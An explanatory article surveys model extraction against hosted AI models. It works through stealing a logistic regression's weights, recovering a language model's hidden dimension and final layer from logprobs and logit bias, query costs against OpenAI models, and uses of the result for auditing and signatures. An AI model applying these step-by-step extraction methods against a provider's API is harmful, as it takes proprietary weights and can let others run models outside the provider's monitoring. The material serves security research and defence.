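# Extracting a hosted AI model's secret parameters through its API

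## What a hosted model keeps secret and what its answers reveal

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's servers. Customers' programs send it requests and receive answers through an interface called an API, and customers pay by the amount of text or the number of predictions. They never receive the model itself, which consists mainly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training that determine the model's outputs. Model extraction, or model stealing, means using only queries and the model's answers to try to recover those parameters or build a model that behaves the same way.

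Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of 78 million US dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anyone who holds the weights can also run the model without the provider's monitoring or restrictions, so RAND treats their theft as a possible matter of national security as well as of lost revenue. The provider computes every answer from the weights, so every answer carries some information about them. How much it carries depends on the computation and on how much of that computation the API exposes.

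### From prompt to answer

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given a prompt $p$, its many layers of computation produce a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden vector $g(p)$; the length $h$ is the hidden dimension, or width, of the model. The final layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary and $h$ columns. Multiplying the hidden vector by this matrix gives one raw score per token, the logit: $z = W g(p)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

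$$P(\text{token } i \mid p) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{l} e^{z_j}}$$

The serving software either picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by these probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. An ordinary user sees only the finished text.

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. In Meta's LLaMA models, hidden vectors have between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens.

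Softmax probabilities reveal the differences between logits but not their common level. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. Someone who receives all the probabilities can recover every difference between logits by taking logarithms and subtracting. Image classifiers and other classifiers usually end with a softmax too, with one logit per class instead of one per token.

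### What an API gives back

Few providers return everything the model computes. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, ranked the possibilities for classifiers from a bare label up to full logits. Language-model APIs add a control called logit bias, with which the caller adds a chosen number to a token's logit before the softmax. Put together, and running roughly from most to least revealing, the kinds of access are these:

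| Access | What the caller gets for each query |
|---|---|
| Full logits | The raw score of every token or class |
| Full probabilities | The softmax output for every token or class |
| Top-K logprobs with logit bias | The log-probabilities of the K likeliest tokens, after the caller has shifted chosen logits |
| Top-K logprobs | The log-probabilities of the K likeliest tokens |
| Logit bias without logprobs | Text only, but text that the caller can push towards or away from chosen tokens |
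| Text or label alone (the hard-label setting) | The chosen token or class, with no scores |

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production language model that returned full logits, and used that case only as a starting point for harder ones. If an API returns logprobs for only five of 100,000 tokens, a caller who can use logit bias to raise any token's logit can choose which five, including unlikely ones. Some image classifiers also return explanations with their predictions, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found a few that used such explanations.

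The settings and outputs available through an API vary by company and even by model. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's text interfaces, a caller can bias a token by anything from −100 to 100 and request the logprobs of up to 20 tokens at each position, but newer reasoning models may not support every setting. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for much of the GPT-5 series but reports that GPT-5.1 did return some logprobs.

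Google, by contrast, made logprobs available for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to help developers understand why the model preferred one word to another. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to calling its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API, lists the logprobs field as "ignored". An extraction method that depends on logprobs may therefore work on one model but not on its successor.

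### What an attacker may be after

"Stealing a model" can refer to several aims, which vary greatly in difficulty. The most modest is to learn the model's size or some detail of its architecture, such as its hidden dimension. A more ambitious aim is to recover some of the parameters, perhaps one layer. Functionally equivalent extraction is more ambitious still, since it means obtaining a model that gives the same output as the target on every possible input. An attacker may instead try only to imitate the target's behaviour on some task. This is the easiest way to get a whole working model, though the copy's weights and even its architecture can be entirely different from the original's.

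Queries cannrecover an exact copy of the parameters, which would be a stronger result than functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues explain why using networks built from ReLU units, which pass a positive input on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying all the weights and the bias leading into one unit by 3 and dividing the weights leading out of it by 3 doesn't change what the network computes, and neither does reordering the units within a layer. Since no query can distinguish the resulting networks from the original, an attacker can at best recover the parameters "up to symmetries".

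In the worst case, an attacker cannot feasibly extract even a functionally equivalent model. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width $3k$ whose output is zero on all but about one in $p^k$ inputs, where $p$ is the number of values each input can take. With ordinary 8-bit pixels $p$ is 256, so a network of only 30 units can have nonzero output on just one input in roughly $10^{24}$, and the attacker needs on the order of $10^{24}$ queries to find it. They also prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, even for somebody who has both sets of weights. These networks are contrived, and ordinary trained ones may be far easier to extract, but the results mean that any efficient method has to assume something about its target.

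For copies that fall short of equivalence there are two yardsticks, and Jagielski and colleagues built their classification of attacks around the difference. Accuracy is agreement with the right answers. Fidelity is agreement with the target model, mistakes included. If $f$ is the target, $\hat f$ the copy, and $y_i$ the correct label for the $i$-th of $N$ test inputs, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big),$$

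where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose the target labels 90 of 100 images correctly. A copy that repeats all 100 of its labels has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A copy that labels every image correctly has an accuracy of 100%, but its fidelity is only 90%, because it fails to reproduce ten errors. With an imperfect target, nobody can maximise both.

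Whether an attacker wants accuracy or fidelity depends on the motive. A thief who wants a free substitute for a paid service wants accuracy, and doesn't need the copy to reproduce the target's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues contrast this with reconnaissance, in which the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack. For example, an attacker might search the copy for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, and then use them on the original. This works better the more closely the copy shares the target's errors. Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" more narrowly, to mean agreement on all inputs, which is the same as functional equivalence.

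The range of aims also explains why some estimates of how hard extraction is seem to contradict each other. RAND's *Model Extraction*, an entry in a guide to AI security, rates the difficulty of training a copycat model on the target's answers as low to moderate when the provider has no safeguards such as query limits. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), calls complete parameter recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

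### Attacks that are easily confused with extraction

Weight exfiltration means copying the stored weight files, either by breaching the provider's systems or with an insider's help. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, stolen passwords and armed break-ins, and has separate entries for model extraction and distillation (training a model on the target's outputs). Exfiltration gives an attacker the exact parameters, which an attacker cannot get by querying the model.

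System-prompt extraction gets a model to reveal the hidden instructions a company places before the user's text. These instructions can be commercially valuable, but they are input to the model and contain none of its weights.

Training-data extraction recovers text that the model memorised, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Zhao and colleagues classify this and prompt theft as kinds of model extraction, although both yield someone's data or wording rather than the model's parameters.

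Side channels are physical or technical traces of the computation, such as its timing, power draw, electromagnetic emissions, or use of a shared memory cache. Carlini and colleagues mention 2020 work by Wei and others in which an attacker running on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. An ordinary API customer lacks that access, and Carlini and colleagues exclude all side channels, including timing, from their own analysis. Providers take precautions against such leaks. OpenAI, for example, adds random characters to streamed answers by default so that the size of each piece reveals less.

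### Solving for the weights of a logistic regression

Logistic regression is the simplest model for which extraction by query succeeds completely. It estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, from $d$ input numbers. Its parameters are one weight per input and a constant $b$, the bias:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out what follows if an API returns this probability. Take its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", and the exponential disappears:

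$$\log \frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)} = w \cdot x + b$$

The attacker chose $x$ and can compute the left-hand side from the answer, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. With $d + 1$ unknowns, $d + 1$ queries are enough.

Consider a target with two inputs, secret weights $w = (2, -1)$ and secret bias $b = 0.5$. Three queries do the job:

| Query $x$ | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
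|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $b = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1 + b = 2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_2 + b = -0.5$ |

Subtracting the bias from the last two lines gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. The attacker now knows all the model's parameters and can compute any further prediction without querying the API again. For the input (1, 1), the log-odds are 1.5 and the probability is 0.8176.

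The attacker has to choose the queries well. If the attacker had sent (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the second input would have stayed at zero and its weight would have remained unknown. Recovery also depends on how precise the API's answers are. If the API rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the original three queries would give weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of about 0.49, which are close but not exact. If it returned only "yes" or "no", the three answers would be yes, yes and no, which fit infinitely many combinations of weights.

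### What the method took from the services of 2016

In 2016 several companies offered to train a model on a customer's data and host it for paying users, and the major services returned high-precision confidence values with their predictions. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. In local tests on two-class logistic regressions, they needed 41 queries on average and at most 113 to copy a model, and the copy's probabilities differed from the original's by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries did not depend on the size of the training set, so an attacker could copy a model that was expensive to train on millions of records by paying for $d + 1$ predictions, where $d$ is the number of input features.

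Extracting a model that recognised handwritten digits from Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents. The attack needed one query per parameter, and the model had 64 weights and a bias for each of the 10 digits. Other models needed more queries than they had parameters, because Amazon by default sorted numerical inputs into bins before the model received them. Tramèr and colleagues first had to find the edges of the bins by varying an input until the output jumped. Their most expensive Amazon model, an income predictor trained on census data, took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. In every case the copy agreed with the target on all the inputs they tested.

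BigML, another service, let owners charge for decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions until it reaches an end point, or leaf. A tree has no equation to solve, but the confidence value differed between leaves often enough for the researchers to tell them apart. By changing one feature of the input at a time, they could trace which questions led to which leaf. They recovered the full structure of a 26-leaf tree for rating credit risks with 1,150 queries.

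Returning labels without confidence values, the obvious remedy, increased the number of queries needed for extraction, but small models still took relatively few. For two-class linear models, an older technique that searches for points where the label flips needed about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as solving equations from the confidence values. A copy that matched more than 99% of labels took 827 queries.

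### Why large networks do not yield to the same method

The attack on logistic regression works by undoing the model's last step, which leaves a linear equation. A neural network has at least one hidden layer of non-linear units between its inputs and outputs, so undoing the last step leaves equations that are non-linear in the unknown weights, and no formula solves for them. Tramèr and colleagues instead used numerical search. They started with a guess, measured how far its probabilities were from the target's, adjusted it, and repeated. With a suitable penalty term, this search always converges on the best answer for a multiclass logistic regression, but for a neural network it can stop at a local minimum, a set of weights that is still wrong even though no small adjustment improves it.

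Their results on the same census data show the difference. Copying a multiclass regression with 530 parameters took 530 queries, and the copy matched the target on every tested input. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, one query per parameter produced a copy that agreed with the target on 97.2% of random inputs. Five queries per parameter, 11,125 in all, raised agreement to 99.99%. That copy is excellent for practical purposes, but the network is very small, and agreement on labels does not establish that the weights are the same.

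By 2024, researchers had developed more refined methods for extracting the parameters of small ReLU networks. Commercial language models are many orders of magnitude larger, and Carlini and colleagues list other obstacles to using these methods on them. The methods change an input by minute amounts and measure how the output responds, whereas a language model accepts only whole tokens. They rely on ReLU units, which production models often replace with smoother functions, and they cannot handle attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) combine information from different positions in a text. They also need outputs to many more decimal places than an API returns. The final layer is the exception, because only the softmax comes between it and the output, and Carlini and colleagues recovered it from two OpenAI models for under 20 dollars.

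## The final layer of a language model

The final layer is vulnerable because its matrix $W$ converts a hidden vector of $h$ numbers into a much longer list of logits. In LLaMA 7B, 4,096 numbers determine 32,000 logits, so the logits must satisfy 27,904 independent exact relations. These relations hold for every prompt and depend only on $W$. Carlini and colleagues found such relations using only API responses, and used them to work out the hidden dimension $h$ and then $W$, up to an unknown $h \times h$ factor.

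### Counting independent answers

Suppose for now that the API returns complete logits. The attacker sends $n$ different prompts and writes each answer as a column of a matrix $Q$, with one row per token. Every column is $W$ times some hidden vector. If $H$ is the matrix with those $n$ hidden vectors as its columns, then

$$Q = W H$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, and $W$ has only $h$ columns, so the rank of $Q$ never exceeds $h$, however many prompts the attacker sends. With enough prompts, the rank reaches $h$, unless the model's hidden vectors span fewer than $h$ dimensions or the columns of $W$ are not independent. The attacker therefore keeps sending prompts until every new answer is a weighted sum of earlier ones.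 The number of independent answers at that point is the hidden dimension.

Rounding errors complicate the count, because they make every new answer look slightly independent of the old ones. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by using the singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation

$$Q = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

in which $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length one and $\Sigma$ is zero except for the singular values on its diagonal. Each singular value measures how strongly the answers vary along one direction, and they run from largest to smallest. Exact arithmetic would give $h$ positive values followed by zeros. Rounding turns the zeros into tiny numbers, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop, measured as a ratio, from one value to the next.

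Carlini and colleagues illustrated this on Pythia-1.4B, an open research model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, all the singular values were substantial, so the width stayed hidden. Prompts beyond that number added only negligible values. The attacker doesn't need logits for the whole vocabulary to find $h$, since almost any set of somewhat more than $h$ tokens gives the same rank. Finding the width is therefore much cheaper than recovering the layer.

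The same decomposition yields the layer's weight matrix $W$, up to an $h \times h$ matrix $G$ that the attacker does not know. If the attacker keeps only the first $h$ singular values and the matching columns of $U$, then $U\Sigma = W G$. Each column of the stolen matrix $\tilde W = U\Sigma$ is therefore a linear combination of the columns of $W$.

### A model with four tokens

Take a model with a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, and a hidden dimension of 2. Just before the final layer, most language models have a normalisation step that rescales every hidden vector to a fixed length. In this example that length is 5. The attacker sends three prompts, for which the hidden vectors happen to be (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−3, 4). The attacker can see neither these vectors nor the rows of $W$, only the logits in the last three columns:

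| Token | Secret row of $W$ | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 5 | −3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | (1, 1) | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 2 | 10 | −10 |

The answers to the first two prompts are linearly independent, since neither is a multiple of the other. The third equals the first minus 1.2 times the second. For token D, this gives 2 − 1.2 × 10 = −10. The singular values are about 16.3, 9.4 and 0. Two of them are nonzero, so the attacker concludes that $h = 2$. With a hundred more prompts, there would still be only two nonzero singular values.

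With exact numbers, the attacker can simply take the first two columns of answers as the stolen layer. (The singular value decomposition does the same job using all the answers at once, which reduces the effect of rounding.) The result is

$$\tilde W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 \\ 4 & 0 \\ 7 & 5 \\ 2 & 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = W G$$

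The numbers are very different from the secret ones, but the rows are related in the same way. In both matrices, C's row is the sum of A's and B's, and D's row is twice A's minus B's. An attacker who sees the logits of A and B for a new prompt can therefore calculate those of C and D.

The attacker can't tell from the rank argument alone whether the provider's model contains $W$ or $\tilde W$. A model with $\tilde W$ as its final layer and hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1.2) would give the same three answers. $G$ has four unknown entries, so the answers determine only four of the eight numbers in $W$.

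### From logprobs to logits

The APIs that Carlini and colleagues attacked returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but they accepted a logit bias. OpenAI's API allowed a bias on up to 300 tokens per query.

Let $R$ be the likeliest token after some prompt, and $i$ a token whose logit the attacker wants. The attacker adds a bias $B$ to token $i$, large enough to push it into the top five. Write $S$ for the denominator of the softmax in this biased query, that is, the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. The answer then contains two logprobs:

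$$y_R = z_R - \log S, \qquad y_i = z_i + B - \log S$$

The attacker doesn't know $S$, but it is the same in both expressions, and subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

In the four-token example, the logits for prompt 1 are 3, 4, 7 and 2, and the likeliest token is C. If the attacker adds 10 to D, its logit becomes 12 and the API returns logprobs of about −0.007 for D and −5.007 for C. The formula gives −5.007 + 0.007 + 10 = 5, which is the true difference between 7 and 2. (Carlini and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign before $B$. That would give −15, so the sign must be a slip.)

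One query can cover four tokens, because one of the five logprobs it returns is needed for the reference token. This works out to 0.25 queries per logit, or 25,000 queries for a complete vector with a vocabulary of 100,000. The attacker learns only the differences between logits, but the rank argument still holds. Subtracting the average logit from each vector gives every vector a mean of zero, and because this operation is linear, the vectors still span at most $h$ dimensions.

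Providers charge by the token, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for ways to get more from each query. They biased one token so heavily that the model kept repeating it, and gave four other tokens a smaller bias that put them in the top five but below the repeated token. After each repetition, the text so far serves as a new prompt, so a single query that produces $m$ tokens yields four logits for each of $m$ prompts.

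### Getting by with less access

A provider might return only the top token's logprob and let callers lower a token's logit by exactly 1, with no other bias. Carlini and colleagues showed that even this is enough. Suppose token $t$ is not the top token and has probability $p$. Lowering its logit by 1 shrinks its share of the softmax denominator, so the top token's logprob rises slightly, from $y_{\text{top}}$ to $y'_{\text{top}}$. The size of the rise gives the probability:

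$$p = \frac{1 - e^{\,y_{\text{top}} - y'_{\text{top}}}}{1 - 1/e}$$

For a token with a probability of one in a million, the rise is only about 0.0000006, so the method is much less precise than comparing two tokens directly.

An API that returns only text can still leak logits if it accepts a logit bias. The attacker sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the token with the highest logit. The attacker then uses binary search to find the bias at which the model switches from its usual token to token $i$. This bias equals the gap between the two logits, and each query halves the range of possible values.

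Searching for one token's logit at a time is slow. Carlini and colleagues sped up the search by biasing many tokens together. The token the model returns must have a higher biased logit than all the others, so a single answer gives many inequalities. The search works best when the biases give every token a similar chance of being returned.

| What the API gives besides logit bias | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
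|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Compare four tokens with a reference | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five logprobs | Solve for five tokens together | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob only | Watch the top token's logprob shift | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Text only | Search for one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Text only | Search for many tokens together | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Text only | The same, with evenly matched tokens | 18.0 | 3.7 |

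Twenty-three bits is nearly seven decimal digits, and 18 bits is more than five. In theory, solving for five tokens together needs only 0.2 queries per logit, but the calculation magnifies rounding errors, so the attacker has to repeat queries. Without logprobs, the best method needs about 15 times as many queries per logit as the best method with them. That is still no more than twice the minimum that Carlini and colleagues calculated for any method without logprobs, under simplified assumptions about how logits are distributed.

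### Tests on models with known weights

Carlini and colleagues first tried the attack on open models, where they could check the results. They measured the error in the stolen layer by finding the matrix $G$ that best aligned its weights with the true ones and taking the root mean square of the remaining differences. This alignment requires the true weights, so it can only be used to evaluate the attack, not to carry it out.

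| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered | Error in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

A matrix of random starting weights would have an error of about 0.02, which is between 33 and 670 times as large as these.

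The attack gave an odd result for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model whose weights are public. It counted 757 dimensions instead of 768. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues collected the model's hidden vectors for 10,000 queries and found that they varied in only 757 directions. At higher numerical precision, the vectors varied in all 768 directions, but only very slightly in the last dozen or so. The attack had correctly measured the number of dimensions the model effectively uses, which can be smaller than the number in its specification.

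Storing the weights less precisely does not prevent the attack. When Carlini and colleagues rounded LLaMA 7B's weights to 8 and then 4 bits, the attack found the same width with the same number of queries.

The singular values can also show whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, the two common kinds of normalisation. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which RMSNorm doesn't do. This subtraction removes one dimension, but a constant that LayerNorm adds afterwards usually hides the loss. If the attacker removes the constant by subtracting the average answer from every answer, the number of dimensions drops by one for LayerNorm and stays the same for RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in answers from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

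### Five OpenAI models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then attacked five models available through its API on 1 January 2024. Ada and babbage were small versions of GPT-3, babbage-002 was a later small model, and the other two were versions of GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at its launch. OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions they recovered were exactly right, but asked them not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

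| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it (US dollars) | Error in the layer | Cost of the layer (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 0.0005 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 0.0007 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | Not extracted | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but withheld | 200 | Not extracted | 2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but withheld | 800 | Not extracted | 8,000 (estimate) |

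Carlini and colleagues recovered the widths of all five models but extracted the final layer of only two. They write that both attacks worked on all five, but they state in the notes to their results table that they did not carry out the layer extraction on the last three, "to preserve security of the weights", and extrapolated the costs from the models' sizes. There is little reason to doubt that the other three extractions would have worked, since they need the same kind of answers, only more of them.

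Recovering ada's layer took up to 20 million queries, and recovering babbage's took up to 40 million. Each GPT-3.5 model would take up to an estimated 400 million, so a limit on how fast a customer can send queries could be a bigger obstacle than the price.

### How much of the model this is

LLaMA 7B's final layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 1.9% of the model's 7 billion parameters. The unknown matrix $G$ has 16.8 million entries, so the API's answers determine about 114 million numbers, and the rest remain unknown.

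The final layer's share of a model's weights falls as models grow, because bigger models have more and wider layers beneath it. In LLaMA 65B, the final layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. In Pythia-70M, a very small model with a vocabulary of 50,304 and a hidden dimension of 512, the final layer makes up more than a third of the weights.

Even a perfect copy of the layer cannot answer a prompt by itself, because the attacker still lacks the rest of the model, which computes the hidden vectors.

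### An independent discovery and its uses

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently developed much the same method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They call the set of outputs a model can produce its "image". In the four-token example, the image is a plane within the four-dimensional space of possible logits.

They applied the method to a January 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI did not confirm the result. The API gave slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. To identify which copy had answered, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query and used the gap between their logprobs. From nearly 6,000 complete outputs, they found a drop in the singular values between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

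Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true width was 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only raise the count and designers traditionally choose powers of two. From that width, they inferred that the model probably used about 7 billion parameters per token. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650, but the case for 4,096 is weak, since widths are often not powers of two. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and two of the four LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656.

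Someone who knows the image needs fewer API calls to get each complete output, because the logits of $h$ suitable tokens determine the whole vector, just as the logits of A and B determine those of C and D in the example. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this would cut the number of calls per complete output from 20,000 to about 800. One person could work out the image and share it with everyone else, which would help anyone who needs complete outputs in bulk, including people training a copy of the model.

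Another use is inversion, the reconstruction of a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that $h$ suitable log-ratios of the output probabilities contain all the information in the final hidden vector, up to an unknown linear transformation. The paper uses this result to compress the logprobs losslessly before giving them to a model that reconstructs the prompt.

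Finlayson and colleagues were most interested in letting customers check on providers. A customer who records a model's image and its logits for some fixed prompts can repeat the measurement later and work out what kind of change the provider has made:

| What has changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the image | No update |
| The logits but not the image | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the final layer alone |
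| The image, by a low-rank correction | A LoRA update, which adds a small correction matrix to the weights |
| The image as a whole | Further training of the full model |

They used Pythia-70M, which has published copies from many points in training, to test how sensitive the image is. An output from the copy saved at step 120,000 fitted that copy's image and no other, not even those of the copies saved just before and after it. They did not test the table on a commercial provider's updates, and they left it to future work to find a practical way of detecting LoRA updates.

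The same check could expose a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if the company disguises the model with a hidden prompt. A match would be strong evidence, but the lack of one would prove little because a small amount of extra training changes the image.

### Narrowing the unknown matrix to a rotation

The rank argument does not constrain $G$, but the normalisation step rules out most choices of it. In the four-token example, the alternative hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1.2) have lengths of 1, 1 and about 1.56. A model that rescales all hidden vectors to the same length cannot produce all three, so an attacker who knows about the normalisation can reject them.

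Carlini and colleagues turned this into a method. Vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, or on a circle if $h = 2$, and multiplying by a matrix turns a sphere into an ellipsoid. In the example, the logits of tokens A and C always satisfy the equation of an ellipse:

$$2 z_A^2 - 2 z_A z_C + z_C^2 = 25$$

The attacker doesn't know the coefficients 2, −2 and 1 at first, but each prompt gives one linear equation in them, so the three prompts in the table are just enough to find them. From the coefficients and the fixed length of 5, the attacker can calculate that the rows of $W$ for A and C have lengths of 1 and $\sqrt 2$ and are 45 degrees apart. The same method gives the length of every row and the angle between any two.

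The orientation of the whole arrangement remains unknown. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, gives the reason in one line. If $O$ is any rotation (or a mirror image), replace the layer $W$ by $W O^{\top}$ and every hidden vector $g$ by $O g$. Undoing a rotation restores the original, so

$$W O^{\top} O g = W g$$

and every logit for every prompt stays the same. No statistical analysis of the logits can separate the two cases.

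That argument holds only if a transformer can produce the rotated hidden vectors, which Carlini and colleagues had proved. The earlier layers can absorb the rotation if each one undoes it on its input and reapplies it to its output. Normalisation does not interfere, because rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged. A stretch would change the lengths, which is why the ellipsoid can rule out stretches but not rotations. In the example, the number of unknowns falls from four to one (the angle of rotation), apart from a possible reflection. In general, it falls from $h^2$ to $h(h-1)/2$, slightly less than half.

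Khilar checked this on an artificial model with a hidden dimension of 64 and recovered the layer, up to a rotation, to the limit of the computer's precision. With random noise added to the logits, the method still found the correct hidden dimension even when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. A provider that adds noise would therefore protect the weights better than the hidden dimension.

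Fitting the ellipsoid is practical only for small models. It has about $h^2/2$ unknown coefficients, and the standard ways of solving for them take time proportional to $h^6$, so doubling the width multiplies the work by 64. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method on Pythia-14M. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, fitted the ellipsoid of a one-million-parameter model with a hidden dimension of 64, and estimated what the queries alone would cost for larger ones:

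| Model | Hidden dimension | Complete outputs needed | Estimated cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | 1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10.8 million | 150,699 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | 16.5 million |

The researchers extrapolate from their timings on 64 processors that the calculation would take thousands of years for a model of the last size. They warn that this figure is only a rough guide and that a faster algorithm could change it.

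In principle, an attacker might also recover the orientation. Providers often store weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, and only one of the infinitely many possible matrices $WG$ would have all its entries on the permitted values. Carlini and colleagues suggest using this to obtain a nearly exact copy, but they note that the search is NP-hard in general and did not attempt it.

### Outputs as signatures

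The property that makes the ellipsoid hard to steal also makes it useful for identifying a model. Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2025 that someone who knows a model's ellipsoid could check whether a single vector of logprobs came from that model, without knowing the prompt. They tested this on four open models, Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. To make the test harder, they first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the flat image of every other model. Each model's own outputs still lay several orders of magnitude closer to its ellipsoid than any other model's outputs did. The method also distinguished Olmo 2 from a copy saved slightly earlier in training.

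The image alone would make a poor signature, because anyone who has extracted it can make up outputs that match it. Making up outputs that lie on the ellipsoid seems to require fitting the ellipsoid first. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law requiring providers to give their ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check whether the answer's logprobs lie on the ellipsoid. The researchers call the signature "forgery-resistant" because they have not ruled out a shortcut, and because the effort of forging it grows only polynomially with the model's width, which is well below the usual standard for cryptographic security.

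In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) studied what an attacker could learn from a ranking of the tokens from most to least likely, without any probabilities. They replaced each logit with its position in the ranking and applied the same singular value decomposition. A sharp drop in the singular values still revealed Pythia-70M's hidden dimension, and the method recovered an approximate version of the final layer. The method works because tokens whose logits tend to rise and fall together also tend to move up and down the ranking together. The proof that it recovers the layer assumes that hidden vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution and that all tokens' logits vary by similar amounts. In their tests, the first assumption held only roughly, and the second held well for most tokens.

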